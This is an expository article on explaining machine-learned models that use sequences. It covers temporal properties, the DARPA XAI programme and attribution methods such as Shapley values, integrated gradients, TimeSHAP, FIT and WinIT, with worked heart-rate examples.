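# Explaining how machine-learned models use time and sequence

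## What a temporal property of a learned model is

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to show people why a machine-learned model gave a particular output. A *model* is a function, and training adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples. A bank's model might take an applicant's income, age and debts and return a probability of default. Those inputs are its *features*, and the best-known XAI methods score each feature's contribution to the output.

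Many models take a sequence of inputs rather than a simple list. A hospital monitor produces a heart-rate reading every hour, a text arrives one word after another, and a robot moves, observes the result and moves again. The model may respond to a rise, a gap or a long wait, none of which can be found in a single step of the sequence. Explaining such a response differs from ranking income against debts, and it requires some vocabulary.

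### Terms

A feature is *static* if it has a single value per case and no place in an order. A date of birth, for example, is static. Sood and Craven (2021), in *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models*, observed that researchers had designed most explanation methods for tables of static features. A sequence is an ordered series of *timesteps*. Each timestep is one reading, one word or one move, and can hold one or more values. The order need not come from time, so the letters of a gene also form a sequence. *The Great Time Series Classification Bake Off* (2016), a comparison of classification algorithms, distinguishes time series problems by the fact that useful features may depend on the order, whatever is being ordered.

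An *attribution* is a score for each part of the input that measures how much that part contributed to the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define it relative to a second input, the *baseline*, which represents absence. They reason that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they implicitly compare it with what would have happened without that cause, so a network also needs an input to compare against. For images, they suggest an all-black one. A baseline is harder to choose for data such as heart rate, where zero means cardiac arrest rather than an absence of information. For sequences, the obvious extension is to score each timestep. *TimeSliver* (2026), which proposes a time-series classifier, defines temporal attribution this way, with a positive score for how far a time point drives the prediction toward the predicted class and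 a negative score for how far it drives the prediction away.

Most such scores are *post-hoc* explanations, meaning they are computed after the model has been trained. The alternative is to build a model simple enough to read directly. Because a post-hoc explanation can be wrong about its model, its *faithfulness* matters. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, 2020) uses this word for how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. For example, if a model only averages a patient's readings, a nurse may well be convinced by the explanation "high risk because heart rate is climbing", even though it doesn't describe what the model does.

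### How a recurrent network, a transformer and a policy handle a sequence

A *recurrent network* takes in one timestep at a time. It keeps a list of internal numbers, the *hidden state*, and at each step it computes a new list from the old list and the new reading. By step 48, any information left from the first reading has gone through 47 further updates. Early neural translation systems typically passed only the final hidden state to the part that wrote the translation. Shickel and Rashidi (2020) note in *Sequential Interpretability*, a review of the field, that such systems could therefore lose the earliest words. *Attention* addressed this by taking a weighted sum of the hidden states from all timesteps, with weights that add up to 1, so that an early word can reach the output directly.

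A *transformer*, the design behind most large language models, drops the step-by-step update and relies on attention to move information between positions. Layer after layer, it recomputes the numbers at each position from a weighted mix of the numbers at other positions. The mixing rule compares contents and takes no account of place, so designers usually supply position separately, by working a code for it into the numbers. (Language models also bar each position from drawing on later ones, which lets in some order by itself.)

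A *policy* is an agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. It can be implemented as a recurrent network, a transformer or a lookup table with no memory. Even a lookup table produces a sequence of states and actions, because each action affects the next state.

### Three heart-rate readings

Two patients can have the same three hourly heart rate readings in a different order, such as 70, 80, 95 beats per minute for one and 95, 80, 70 for the other. The mean (81.7), median, maximum and spread are the same for both, but a model that computes the last reading minus the first returns 25 for one patient and −25 for the other.

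A static summary, which ignores the order of the values, cannot explain why the two patients get opposite outputs, because it is the same for both. Adding more static summaries, such as quartiles or the number of readings above 90, does not help, because they are also the same for both patients.

Scores per timestep are better but still limited. With a baseline of 81.7 at every hour, the model returns 0, since it subtracts the first reading from the last. For the rising patient, the first reading contributes 11.7 (it is below the baseline, and the model subtracts it), the middle one 0 and the last 13.3, which add up to 25. For the falling patient, the scores are −13.3, 0 and −11.7. The same reading of 95 scores 13.3 at the end of the series and −13.3 at the start, so the scores clearly depend on position.

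A second model could instead add up how far the first and last readings lie from 81.7 in either direction. For the rising patient it also returns 25, with the same scores of 11.7, 0 and 13.3. But it doesn't measure rising, because it returns 25 for the falling patient too. The rising patient's scores alone are therefore not enough to tell the two models apart. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026), a preprint, makes the related point that what matters in a temporal model is how a value at one time influenced variables at another, and that one number per variable and timestep may lose that relation.

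### The kinds of temporal property

A *temporal property* is a fact about a sequence that depends on order, duration, trend or delay, and that a model may respond to. These four kinds of property overlap a good deal, but each can matter without the others.

*Order*, the simplest property, is which value came before which. The natural way to check whether a model uses it is to shuffle the values. The three readings have six orderings, and last minus first gives a different result for each (25, 15, 10, −10, −15, −25), while the mean is always 81.7. Sood and Craven built artificial models around this contrast. Some took the maximum or the average over a stretch of the series, which stays the same when the values inside the stretch are shuffled. Others took weighted averages, which shuffling changes. They treated the stretch itself, the *window*, as a separate property. This makes sense because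 a model that averages the last six of 48 hours gives the same output however those six readings are ordered, but swapping the readings of hour 10 and hour 45 will generally change its output.

A *trend* is a sustained change in one direction. With three equally spaced readings, the slope of the best-fitting line is exactly half the last-minus-first difference (for the rising patient, a gain of 12.5 beats per minute every hour), so the toy model is in effect a trend detector. Order can also matter without a trend, as when a model responds to whether a fever came before or after a rash.

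Moerchen (2011), in a set of tutorial slides, defines *duration* as the persistence of an event over several time points. Suppose one patient's six hourly heart rate readings are 95, 95, 95, 70, 70, 70 and another's are 95, 70, 95, 70, 95, 70. Both patients have three readings above 90, and reordering the readings doesn't change that count. The longest unbroken run above 90 is three readings for the first patient and one for the second. "How long was the heart rate high?" can refer to the count or the longest run, but only the run depends on the order of the readings.

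*Delay* is the time between one event and another, such as a drug and the fall in heart rate that follows it. *Capturing the temporal constraints of gradual patterns* (2021) defines delays in a strict form, exactly a time t later or earlier, and a loose form, almost t later or earlier. Both forms require more than the order of events, because "two hours later" has no meaning in a list of events without times. *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining* (2020), a survey, distinguishes sequences in which only the order matters, such as text and DNA, from those in which each value also has an absolute position, such as a timestamp. Counting timesteps is enough to measure a delay when readings come at fixed intervals, but not for blood tests, which happen when a doctor orders them.

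*Periodicity* is repetition at a regular interval, such as a nightly dip in heart rate. Moerchen's list includes periodicity, order and duration, as well as concurrency. Concurrent events occur close together in time but in no particular order, so timing can matter even when order does not.

Agents add one more kind of temporal property, the *dependence of one decision on later ones*. Suppose a delivery robot with 30% of its battery left drives past a waiting parcel to reach the charger. The detour gains nothing by itself, but it makes sense because the robot has a long trip two decisions later. Shuffling the robot's past readings would not expose this dependence, since the trip has not happened yet. Training on delayed rewards has shaped which actions the policy favours now, even though it cannot observe future events.

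### A sequence as input does not prove that order matters

A model can classify time series without using the order of their values. In *Never a Dull Moment*, Henderson, Bryant and Fulcher (2023) gave a simple linear classifier only the mean and standard deviation of each series, which do not depend on the order of the values. They ran it on the 128 problems of a standard archive for time-series classification. It beat chance on 69 of them and made no errors on two. In one of those two, the task was to tell a "Young" from an "Old" actor by the path of the hand in a pointing gesture. The younger actor's hand had a lower and less variable coordinate, which fits a shorter person with a shorter arm.

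Adding 22 further features, many of which describe dynamics, raised accuracy by an average of 33.7 percentage points over the 124 problems that allowed the comparison. Some of that gain may not come from order, because a few of the 22 describe the shape of the distribution of values. Henderson and colleagues also found no statistical difference on 45 of the 124 problems. When they used brain-scan time series to distinguish people with schizophrenia from healthy controls, the extra features lowered balanced accuracy, which weights both groups equally, from 67.5% to 63.6%. An explanation of a classifier on such data in terms of rhythms and trends deserves some suspicion until somebody has checked that the order matters to that classifier.

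Sood and Craven ran that kind of check on a recurrent network that predicts death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. Of the network's 76 features, 31 were important to its predictions, and the important windows were almost always in the more recent hours. For some of the 31, shuffling the values inside the window made the predictions significantly worse. Sood and Craven concluded that the model may be detecting trends. They were right to be cautious, because a shuffle breaks trends, runs and delays all at once, so it can show that order matters but not which temporal property is responsible.

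### Four things that "explaining over time" can mean

People use the phrase for at least four different questions, and the intensive-care ward can supply an example of each.

In the most common case, a model takes *a sequence as input* and gives a single output, such as one predicted risk from 48 hours of readings. With 76 features, scoring each feature at each hour produces 3,648 scores. *CoLaX* (2026), a method for explaining time-series classifiers, describes a shift in research from single points toward whole subsequences. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) classes this case as static prediction, even for a recurrent model, as long as the evaluation concerns one prediction. "Static" here refers to the fixed mapping from input to output, so the features can still be temporal.

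A forecaster produces a sequence of outputs. If the same 3,648 inputs are used to forecast one variable for each of the next 12 hours, scoring each input for each hour takes 43,776 scores, and these would still not capture any dependence between the forecasts. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* leaves that dependence out of its analysis and lists it as an open problem. The dependence is hard to ignore in language models, because each word they produce becomes part of the input for the next.

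Someone may instead ask about *a hidden state that changes*, meaning what the network carries at hour 20 and how the input at hour 21 changes it. Shickel and Rashidi distinguish methods that trace a prediction back to elements of the input from methods that examine the mechanism inside. They review work on a recurrent network for drivers' GPS traces, in which particular neurons reacted to speed changes and to possible GPS failures. Scores assigned to elements of the input would not reveal which neurons react this way.

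The last case is *a chain of actions*, as when software repeatedly orders tests, reads the results and adjusts a dose. Chaduvula and colleagues describe such behaviour as a *trajectory*, an alternating record of internal states, actions and observations, and treat success or failure as a property of the whole trajectory. Typical questions are why the agent chose a certain tool, or why it failed to recover after an error. For agents that run on language models, *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) includes user messages, tool interactions, retrieved observations, memory and system instructions among the possible causes.

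A model itself changes during training, and one can ask what it had learned by a given point. In the four cases above, by contrast, the trained numbers normally stay fixed while time passes in the data or in the world. These two kinds of change are easiest to confuse in agents that learn from reward, because an agent's "past experience" can mean either the earlier steps of its present task or the episodes it trained on. *TREX* (2026), a method for explaining such agents, describes earlier work that traces a policy's decisions to particular trajectories in its training data by training smaller policies without those trajectories and seeing what changes. This helps show where the policy's rule came from, but does not explain how the trained policy uses the sequence it is given.

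## Why methods for static features developed first

Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, had its most publicised early successes with images. Shickel and Rashidi found it unsurprising that most interpretability research had also focused on images. A photograph counts as static because each pixel has a single value and no place in time. In *Explaining Time Series Classifiers Through Post-Hoc XAI Methods Capturing Temporal Dependencies*, a doctoral project presented in 2025, Mekonnen names three methods that researchers adapted from computer vision to time series. Saliency maps (2013) measure how strongly the output reacts to a tiny change in each pixel. Layer-wise relevance propagation (2015) passes the output back through the network, layer by layer, to divide it among the parts of the input. LIME (2016) runs the model on many altered copies of one input, fits a simple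 linear model to the results, and uses the linear model's coefficients as importance scores.

Each of these methods works on a list of input values and a single output, so a researcher can use a heart-rate series instead of an image and treat every hour as a separate feature. This made the methods easy to apply to sequences, and may have made methods designed for sequences seem less urgent.

### The DARPA programme

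Funding may have mattered too. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, formulated a programme on explainable AI in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, 2021). A programme that funded only explanations of classifiers, which sort inputs into classes, would have steered research toward static features. But the three methods above predate the programme's first year, so the programme cannot be the original cause.

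It also funded work on models other than classifiers. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a briefing for prospective bidders, set out two problem areas, and bidders could choose either or both. In "data analytics", a model would pick out events of interest in images, video and other media and explain its choices to an intelligence analyst. In "autonomy", an agent such as a simulated drone would use reinforcement learning (training by reward) "to learn sequential decision policies". After the mission, it would explain its behaviour so that an operator could decide what to delegate next time.

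Of the eleven teams that built systems, five worked only on analytics, three only on autonomy and three on both. These figures come from Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, a 2019 account by the programme's manager and the leader of its evaluation team. Six teams out of eleven is hardly neglect. What the programme mostly left out was series of measurements. All eight analytics teams worked with images or video, and nothing like a heart-rate trace appears among the test problems that Gunning and Aha list for them. (Video is of course a sequence of frames, and several teams tried to recognise activities in it.)

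Classifiers were also more prominent than agents when DARPA presented its results. Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of DARPA slides, highlights four pieces of research. One improved a classifier of birds, dogs and aircraft, one explained how a classifier detected collapsed lungs in medical images, and one helped people find classifiers that an attacker had tampered with. Only the fourth, on a self-driving car that takes written advice, involved an agent.

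### What the autonomy teams found

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that a team led by Charles River Analytics trained to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a board while dodging enemies. The agent played well and made some escapes that looked clever. The team wanted to explain its moves by saying, for instance, that it went west because of an enemy and would otherwise have kept going. But the agent did not react consistently to whether an enemy was there, and its score fell sharply when the team removed enemies, moved the player or marked parts of the board as already visited. It had memorised good moves for familiar situations, so its moves had no general reason that an explanation method could find.

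The team then moved to StarCraft II, a strategy game, where a person could give an agent control of one of two groups of marines. With explanations, people understood the agent better and scored higher when playing with it. The researchers found no evidence of a significant improvement without explanations. The explanations pointed to features of the current situation, such as the number of enemies in the top half of the map. They covered a sequence of decisions one at a time, much as a static method would.

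Work at Oregon State University dealt more directly with the future. *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 124 people tried to predict 14 decisions of an agent in a simple tank game. Some people saw saliency maps, some saw bars that broke down the rewards the agent expected from each action, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. Only those who saw both described the agent's reasoning significantly better than the control group. In every group, success at predicting the agent's decisions varied widely from one decision to the next.

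The researchers then built an agent that plans ahead in StarCraft II, and showed people its search tree, a branching diagram of possible actions and the states the agent expected them to lead to. Eleven people who saw the tree made 48 statements that drew on the explanations, compared with 20 from eleven people whose agent had no model of the future. In a later study, some participants followed a review process the researchers had adapted from the US Army. They predicted the agent's next moves, watched what happened and worked out why. They reported 13.2 problems on average, compared with 6.3 for people who had the same explanations without the review. Those who did the review also found significantly more of the agent's ten known flaws, and a larger share of their reports were correct.

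So DARPA did fund work on sequential decisions, and some of it was useful. But the results came late, mostly from games, and were of little use to someone with a model of hospital readings. Explaining why methods for such models lagged requires looking at the data themselves.

### The number of values to score

A table with D features needs D scores per case, while a series with T timesteps and D variables needs T × D, so 48 hours of 76 readings need 3,648. The number of possible subsets grows much faster. Each input can be present or absent, so n inputs have 2ⁿ subsets, and each extra hour of 76 readings multiplies that number by 2⁷⁶, or about 7.6 × 10²².

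Liu and Zhang (2022), in *REX*, a method that adds information about order to existing explanations, measured how long explanations take in practice. They used Anchors, a technique that looks for a small set of conditions sufficient for the model's output. It took 48 seconds on average to explain a recurrent network that judged the sentiment of sentences, and 665 seconds for one that detected anomalies in heart traces. The second figure is high even though Liu and Zhang had limited the explanations to the 20 steps before each anomaly. (The two networks differ in other ways, so length may not be the only cause.)

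Work on images shows that size alone didn't delay methods for time and sequence. A small photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 positions, far more than the intensive-care record, and researchers handled them by scoring patches of neighbouring pixels. Time steps can be grouped into windows in the same way. SHAP averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (García-García and Hidalgo, 2025) reviews versions that score whole windows. Mekonnen notes that changing a window's width can change the explanation. Still, the difficulty with having many cells is the amount of computation, which better engineering can reduce.

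### Timesteps without a fixed meaning

"Income" means the same thing for every loan applicant, so an analyst can average its importance scores over thousands of applicants to learn how much the model relies on it. Hour 20 in intensive care has no such shared meaning, because one patient may be recovering by then while another is in crisis. Suppose 48 patients each have one decisive spike in heart rate, each at a different hour, and a method scores every spike 1 and everything else 0. The average score is then 1/48 at every hour. An analyst looking only at these averages could conclude that no moment matters much, even though a single moment decided every case.

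Sequences of different lengths cause a related problem. Liu and Zhang point out that standard explanations of a single case describe only inputs of the same length as the original, because the methods change values at fixed positions. Some methods for text can also delete a word. In their example, a network rates "He never fails in any exam" as positive and "He never attends any lecture, so he fails in any exam" as negative. Anchors explains both ratings the same way, by the presence of "never" and "fails". REX adds a condition on the distance between the words. The first sentence is rated positive because "never" comes right before "fails", and the second is rated negative because it doesn't.

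To find such conditions, REX also tests the model on inputs with some elements deleted or two neighbouring elements swapped. For the sentiment network, the share of inputs to which an explanation applied rose from 5.1% to 12.3%. For the heart traces, it rose from 4.6% to 8.7%, but the explanations' precision fell from 99.3% to 93.5%.

Pixels have no fixed meaning either, since a dog can appear anywhere in a photograph. Any method that can refer only to fixed positions faces this obstacle in principle, whatever the data. The obstacle is much smaller for methods that can refer to relations or events. Mekonnen, for example, describes a time series by its rises and falls, each with a start time, a duration and an average gradient.

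### Removing a reading can create an impossible input

Many methods measure what a reading contributed by replacing it with a baseline value. If a patient's four hourly heart rates are 82, 84, 83 and 85, replacing the third with 0 implies that the heart stopped and then resumed at 85. Replacing it with 140, from another patient, creates a spike that may never occur in the data. The model has not learned from such cases, so its output for them is a poor guide to how it handles real ones.

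The obvious remedy is to stay *on-manifold*, which means using only inputs that could occur in the data, but this can hide a reading's importance. When the neighbouring readings are 84 and 85, a plausible replacement such as 84.5 barely changes the series. A method that removes one reading at a time will therefore give that hour a score near zero, even if the model relies on it heavily. The two kinds of replacement measure different things, so someone has to choose between them, and faster computers do not help with that choice. Researchers have since studied how correlated timesteps damage importance scores, using both a proof and experiments.

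Static features can be correlated too, as income and debts usually are, but time series tend to have this problem throughout, often in several forms at once. García-García and Hidalgo list autocorrelation (values that resemble earlier ones), seasonality and sudden changes of regime among the reasons why standard explanations of economic models can be unreliable or make no economic sense. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, name highly correlated inputs as a difficulty in engineering as well. Of the technical obstacles, correlation is the most plausible candidate for a fundamental difficulty that especially affects sequences.

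### Outputs that are sequences

The scores for a classifier explain one number, its output for the class in question, but a forecasting model outputs a curve. A doctor might want to know why the model predicts a heart rate of 120 at hour 12, why the forecast peaks where it does, or why it falls slowly afterwards. These questions can have different answers even for the same model and input.

A researcher could explain each hour of the forecast separately, so the focus on single outputs is partly a habit. It has carried over into work on sequences. In REX, Liu and Zhang define a model as a function from a sequence to one number and limit their discussion to such models. Explaining how the outputs depend on one another remains harder. Palar and colleagues list the explainability of dynamical systems, whose states change over time, among the open challenges, and Dagstuhl, a German centre for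 computer science, held a seminar on explaining sequential decisions in 2024.

### The true explanation is rarely known

No trained network comes with a record of the true reasons for its outputs, whether it handles loans, photographs or heart rates. Researchers therefore create artificial data in which they decide what determines the right answer. *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues, 2026) reviews the software for explaining time-series classifiers. The synthetic datasets in these packages come with reference explanations, but the two clinical datasets do not. Even a synthetic reference may not match the network's actual reasons, because the network may reach the right answer in a way that the creator of the data did not plan.

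*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) compares methods on artificial images, time series and tables. On the time series, LIME and RISE (which masks random parts of the input) did best, while two variants of SHAP, one based on windows and one on regions of interest, did only moderately well. No method closely matched the true distribution of importance on the time series, but two came very close on the tables. The tables were also simpler, which the paper gives as the likely reason for the better scores, so the difference is not strong evidence that time is the difficulty.

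The lack of a known correct explanation also makes software errors hard to catch. Peter and colleagues found that the same method can give substantially different explanations in different packages, and with real patients' data it is hard to tell which package to trust. Not having a known answer is an obstacle in principle, but it applies to static features too.

### Reading a plot and reading a photograph

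When an explanation highlights part of a photograph, anyone can see whether that part covers the dog. This check exposes gross errors, although it tests only whether the explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful to the model. Peter and colleagues argue that people can't check explanations this way for many time series, because the raw signal looks like noise even to experts.

One example is a network that distinguishes female from male speakers in recordings of the word "nine". On a plot of the sound wave over time, the points marked as important were scattered across the peaks. When the same explanation was expressed in frequencies, the highest scores fell within the typical pitch range of each voice, 165 to 255 hertz for the woman and 90 to 155 for the man. The example shows only one recording of each, so it illustrates the point without testing it. Cardiologists, however, can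 read an electrocardiogram directly because they have learned which shapes indicate disease. How hard a plot is to read seems to depend mostly on the reader's training and the form of the plot, so this difficulty is the least fundamental of the obstacles.

An explanation can also be complete but unreadable. Dodge and colleagues report that the StarCraft II agent's search tree contained the full rationale for each decision, but was so large that they needed several rounds of design and testing to make it usable.

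### How large the gap is now

Peter and colleagues searched GitHub in December 2025 and found six packages, out of 589 repositories, that met their criteria. An earlier survey had found only one package with explicit support for time series as of 2022. The six packages contain 51 explanation methods, and developers say they made 16 of these for time series. One of the 16 can express its explanations in frequencies. Of 52 measures for evaluating explanations, 44 work with time series, but researchers developed only two specifically for time series. Quantus, the package with the most GitHub stars, offers 26 explanation methods, none specific to time series.

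Some of the dedicated methods adapt older ones. Time Forward Tunnel, for instance, makes an existing method score each reading without using any later readings. These counts cover packaged software and leave out much of the research, because Peter and colleagues excluded little-used code, where new methods are likely to start.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer questions about 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model agreed with the researchers on 88% of a small sample. Applications to computer vision appeared in 46% of the papers, language in 26%, and speech or audio in less than 1%. Text is a sequence, and researchers have studied language models closely, so the figure for language complicates any claim that the field has ignored sequences. The shortage of research looks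 more severe for measured signals.

User studies in medicine show a smaller imbalance. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) counts 35 papers that used tables, 27 that used images and 12 that used time series. Eight of the 12 also count as tabular because they drew on raw health records, so four used time series alone. Only four papers used text.

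Many statements about the gap come from people who are building something to fill it. Mekonnen, who writes that most methods suit images and tables, is developing new ones for time series, and Liu and Zhang point out the limits of existing techniques to introduce REX. They may well be right, but they have an interest in stressing the problem. Moshkovitz and colleagues have less of an interest in doing so, since they want the field to put less effort into new methods. A shortage of dedicated methods also doesn't necessarily mean that the existing explanations are worse. On the artificial time series, general-purpose LIME did better than the windowed variant of SHAP. Mekonnen describes one of the new methods as competitive with LIME and SHAP but only occasionally better.

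## Scoring which moments mattered

Most methods built for sequences are based on two general ones, Shapley values and integrated gradients. The example is again the model that returns the last reading minus the first, for the patient with readings of 70, 80 and 95, but the baseline is now a steady 80.

### Shapley values and integrated gradients

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where the problem is to divide a payout fairly among players who earned it together. Here the inputs are the players and the model's output is the payout. *A Comprehensive Guide to Explainable AI* (2024) describes a feature's Shapley value as its marginal contribution to the prediction, averaged over all possible subsets of features. For n inputs, the formula is

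$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

N is the set of all inputs, and S is any subset that leaves out input i. The value v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have their real values and the others have the baseline value. The fraction is a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The result is the same as restoring the real inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much the output changes when input i returns. (This order has nothing to do with time.)

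With all three readings at 80, the model returns 0. Restoring only the first reading gives 80 − 70 = 10, restoring only the last gives 95 − 80 = 15, and restoring both gives 25. The first reading adds 10 regardless of which other readings have been restored, so its average contribution is 10. The last always adds 15 and the middle one adds nothing, so the scores are 10, 0 and 15, which sum to 25.

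Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in 2017, moves all the inputs gradually from the baseline to their real values. Along the way, it measures how sensitive the output is to each input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

F is the model, x the real input, x′ the baseline, and α the fraction of the way from the baseline to the real input. The derivative is the rate at which the output changes as input i changes. For a model that outputs the last reading minus the first, the derivative is −1 for the first reading, 0 for the middle one and 1 for the last, at every point on the path. The first reading therefore scores (70 − 80) × (−1) = 10, the middle one 0, and the last (95 − 80) × 1 = 15.

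The two methods agree here because the model only adds and subtracts. Suppose instead that the model returns 1, for an alarm, if the last reading exceeds the first by at least 20, and 0 otherwise. Restoring only the first or only the last reading produces a difference of 10 or 15, which is too small to trigger the alarm, but restoring both triggers it, so the Shapley values are 0.5, 0 and 0.5. Integrated gradients fails on this model because the output is flat except at one jump, so the derivative is zero wherever it exists.

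Integrated gradients requires a model with informative gradients and a way to compute them. Shapley values use only the model's outputs, but computing them requires an output for every subset of the inputs.

### Two readings, but no rise

A doctor who sees the scores 10, 0 and 15 can tell that the first and last readings raised the output, but not that the model compares them. She might guess that it does, since one reading is low and the other high, but she cannot confirm this from the scores.

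The alarm model illustrates the loss. For the original patient, its scores of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 are also the correct Shapley values for a second model that gives half a point for a first reading below 75 and half a point for a last reading above 90. The second model never compares the two readings. If another patient's heart rate goes from 76 to 100, the alarm model returns 1 and the second model returns 0.5.

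Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* that scores for each variable and hour show which individual inputs matter but not which clinical concepts the model uses. They propose a method that finds patterns instead. Sood and Craven's shuffling test partly addresses this criticism, but it describes the model as a whole, not its prediction for a particular patient.

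The methods in the rest of this section still produce scores. They differ mainly in how they remove a reading and whether they account for its effect on later predictions.

### Scoring a whole history

When applied to a recurrent network, the standard version of SHAP varies only the current input and ignores the hidden state, so the latest event receives all the credit and earlier events receive none. Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) addressed this in *TimeSHAP* by varying the whole sequence. They tested the method on a network that Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, used to detect thieves who had taken over a client's bank account. The network took a history of logins, transactions and changes to account settings and produced a risk score for the latest transaction.

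TimeSHAP requires the history, the average value of each feature in the training data, and a way to query the model. It arranges the history as a grid, with a column for each event and a row for each feature. To remove an event, it replaces the whole column with the training averages. To remove a feature, it replaces the row, so that the feature is missing from every event. It then runs the model on many altered grids and fits a simple linear approximation to the outputs:

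$$g(z)=w_0+\sum_i w_i z_i$$

Here zᵢ is 1 if event or feature i is present and 0 if averages have replaced it. The constant w₀ is the output for a history made entirely of averages, and wᵢ is the score for i. The fit weights the subsets unequally so that the scores approximate Shapley values.

The bank histories in Bento and colleagues' sample had a median of 138.5 events. A history of 139 events has 2¹³⁹ subsets, of which they could try only 32,000, so their method, TimeSHAP, groups old events. It works backwards from the latest event, at each step splitting the history into an older and a newer block and computing Shapley values for the two, which takes only four combinations. Once the older block's score is close enough to zero, TimeSHAP treats that block as a single event.

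With the tolerance the researchers chose, grouping reduced the median length to 14 and raised the share of histories short enough for an exact calculation from 10% to 58.3%. The scores also varied less across repeated calculations, although the standard deviation was still about as large as the average score (a ratio of 0.98, down from 1.71). One risk of grouping is that old events with opposite effects could cancel out within the block.

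TimeSHAP can also score single cells, such as the amount of one transaction. It first finds the most important events and features, then scores the cells where they cross and combines the rest into a few groups. Bento and colleagues illustrate this with a grid of 60 events and 10 features, in which two events and three features stand out. TimeSHAP then scores 13 groups instead of 600 cells.

On average, the latest event accounted for 41% of the score and earlier events for 59%. In one case, a client with a history of 286 events had a risk score of 0.84. The latest transaction contributed only 0.001, while a change to the account settings four events earlier contributed 0.48, the login after it 0.049, and the next two transactions 0.089 and 0.24. Fraud analysts recognise a settings change followed by a login and a payment as typical of a stolen account. TimeSHAP only produced a score for each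 event, and people found this pattern by looking up what the events were.

The evidence for the method is mostly this kind of agreement with experts, which shows that the explanations are plausible but not that they are faithful. One finding, a notably high score for the client's age, led to an independent audit, which found that the false-positive rate differed for older clients.

### Scoring readings as they arrive

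A hospital model may update its prediction every hour, and a doctor may want to know which new reading caused the latest change. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, designed a method called FIT (Feature Importance in Time) for such models. It compares predictions using the KL divergence, KL(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q), which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The score of a reading, or a set of readings S, at time t is

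$$I(x_S,t)=\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|X_{0:t})\,\|\,p(y|X_{0:t-1})\big)-\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|X_{0:t})\,\|\,p(y|X_{0:t-1},x_{S,t})\big)$$

The first term measures how much the prediction changed when all the new readings arrived. The second measures how much of that change remains unexplained if only the readings in S arrive. If a reading accounts for the entire change, the second term is zero and the reading gets the highest possible score.

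Suppose a patient's predicted risk of death rises from 20% to 60% when a new heart rate and a new blood pressure arrive. The first term is 0.382, using natural logarithms. If the heart rate alone would have raised the risk to 50%, the second term is 0.020 and the heart rate scores 0.362. If the blood pressure alone would have raised it only to 25%, the blood pressure scores 0.108. A reading that would by itself have lowered the risk to 10% scores −0.369. (A negative score means that the reading alone takes the prediction further from its new value. It does not always mean that the reading lowers the risk.)

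To measure the effect of the heart rate alone, FIT fills in the missing blood pressure using a *generator*, a second network that learns from the same kind of data to produce plausible readings. The generator draws many possible blood pressures, given the patient's past and the new heart rate, and FIT averages the model's predictions over them. FIT therefore needs training data as well as the model, but not the correct answers for those data.

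Tonekaboni and colleagues tested FIT on artificial series in which they knew which readings were important. They measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when a method ranks every important reading above all the others. In one dataset, the series switched between two hidden states, each with its own important feature, and the right answer was that feature at the moment of the switch. FIT scored 0.171, which was poor but still far better than the 0.041 scored by the next best method, integrated gradients. On a simpler dataset with sudden spikes, FIT scored 0.866, while a method that replaced readings with random values from the data scored 0.932.

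The researchers also tested FIT on intensive-care records, where they had no correct answers to compare its scores with. For a model that predicted death, they took patients whose risk had changed sharply and removed the 50 readings with the highest scores. This reduced a standard measure of the model's accuracy by 0.133, compared with 0.095 for the next best method. For a second model, which predicted treatments such as ventilation, five other methods caused a larger drop than FIT.

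FIT scores a reading only by how it changes the model's output when it arrives. In the last-minus-first model, the opening reading of 70 still affects the output at hour 3, but FIT assigns it no importance for that output. Tonekaboni and colleagues acknowledged that capturing delayed effects would require extending FIT with a generator that covers several timesteps, and suggested that this would also help with gradual trends.

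Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, built a method along those lines, called WinIT. Like FIT, it needs a model that makes a prediction at every timestep, and data to train a generator. Because neighbouring readings can mask the removal of a single one, WinIT removes whole stretches and compares them:

$$I(S,a,b)=i(S)_a^b-i(S)_{a+1}^b$$

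The term i(S) with limits a and b is the change in the prediction at time b when the generator replaces feature S from time a through time b. Subtracting the change when the replacement starts one step later gives the contribution of the reading at time a. When a and b are the same, there is nothing to subtract. WinIT then averages a reading's effects over a window of predictions, starting with the one at the reading's own timestep.

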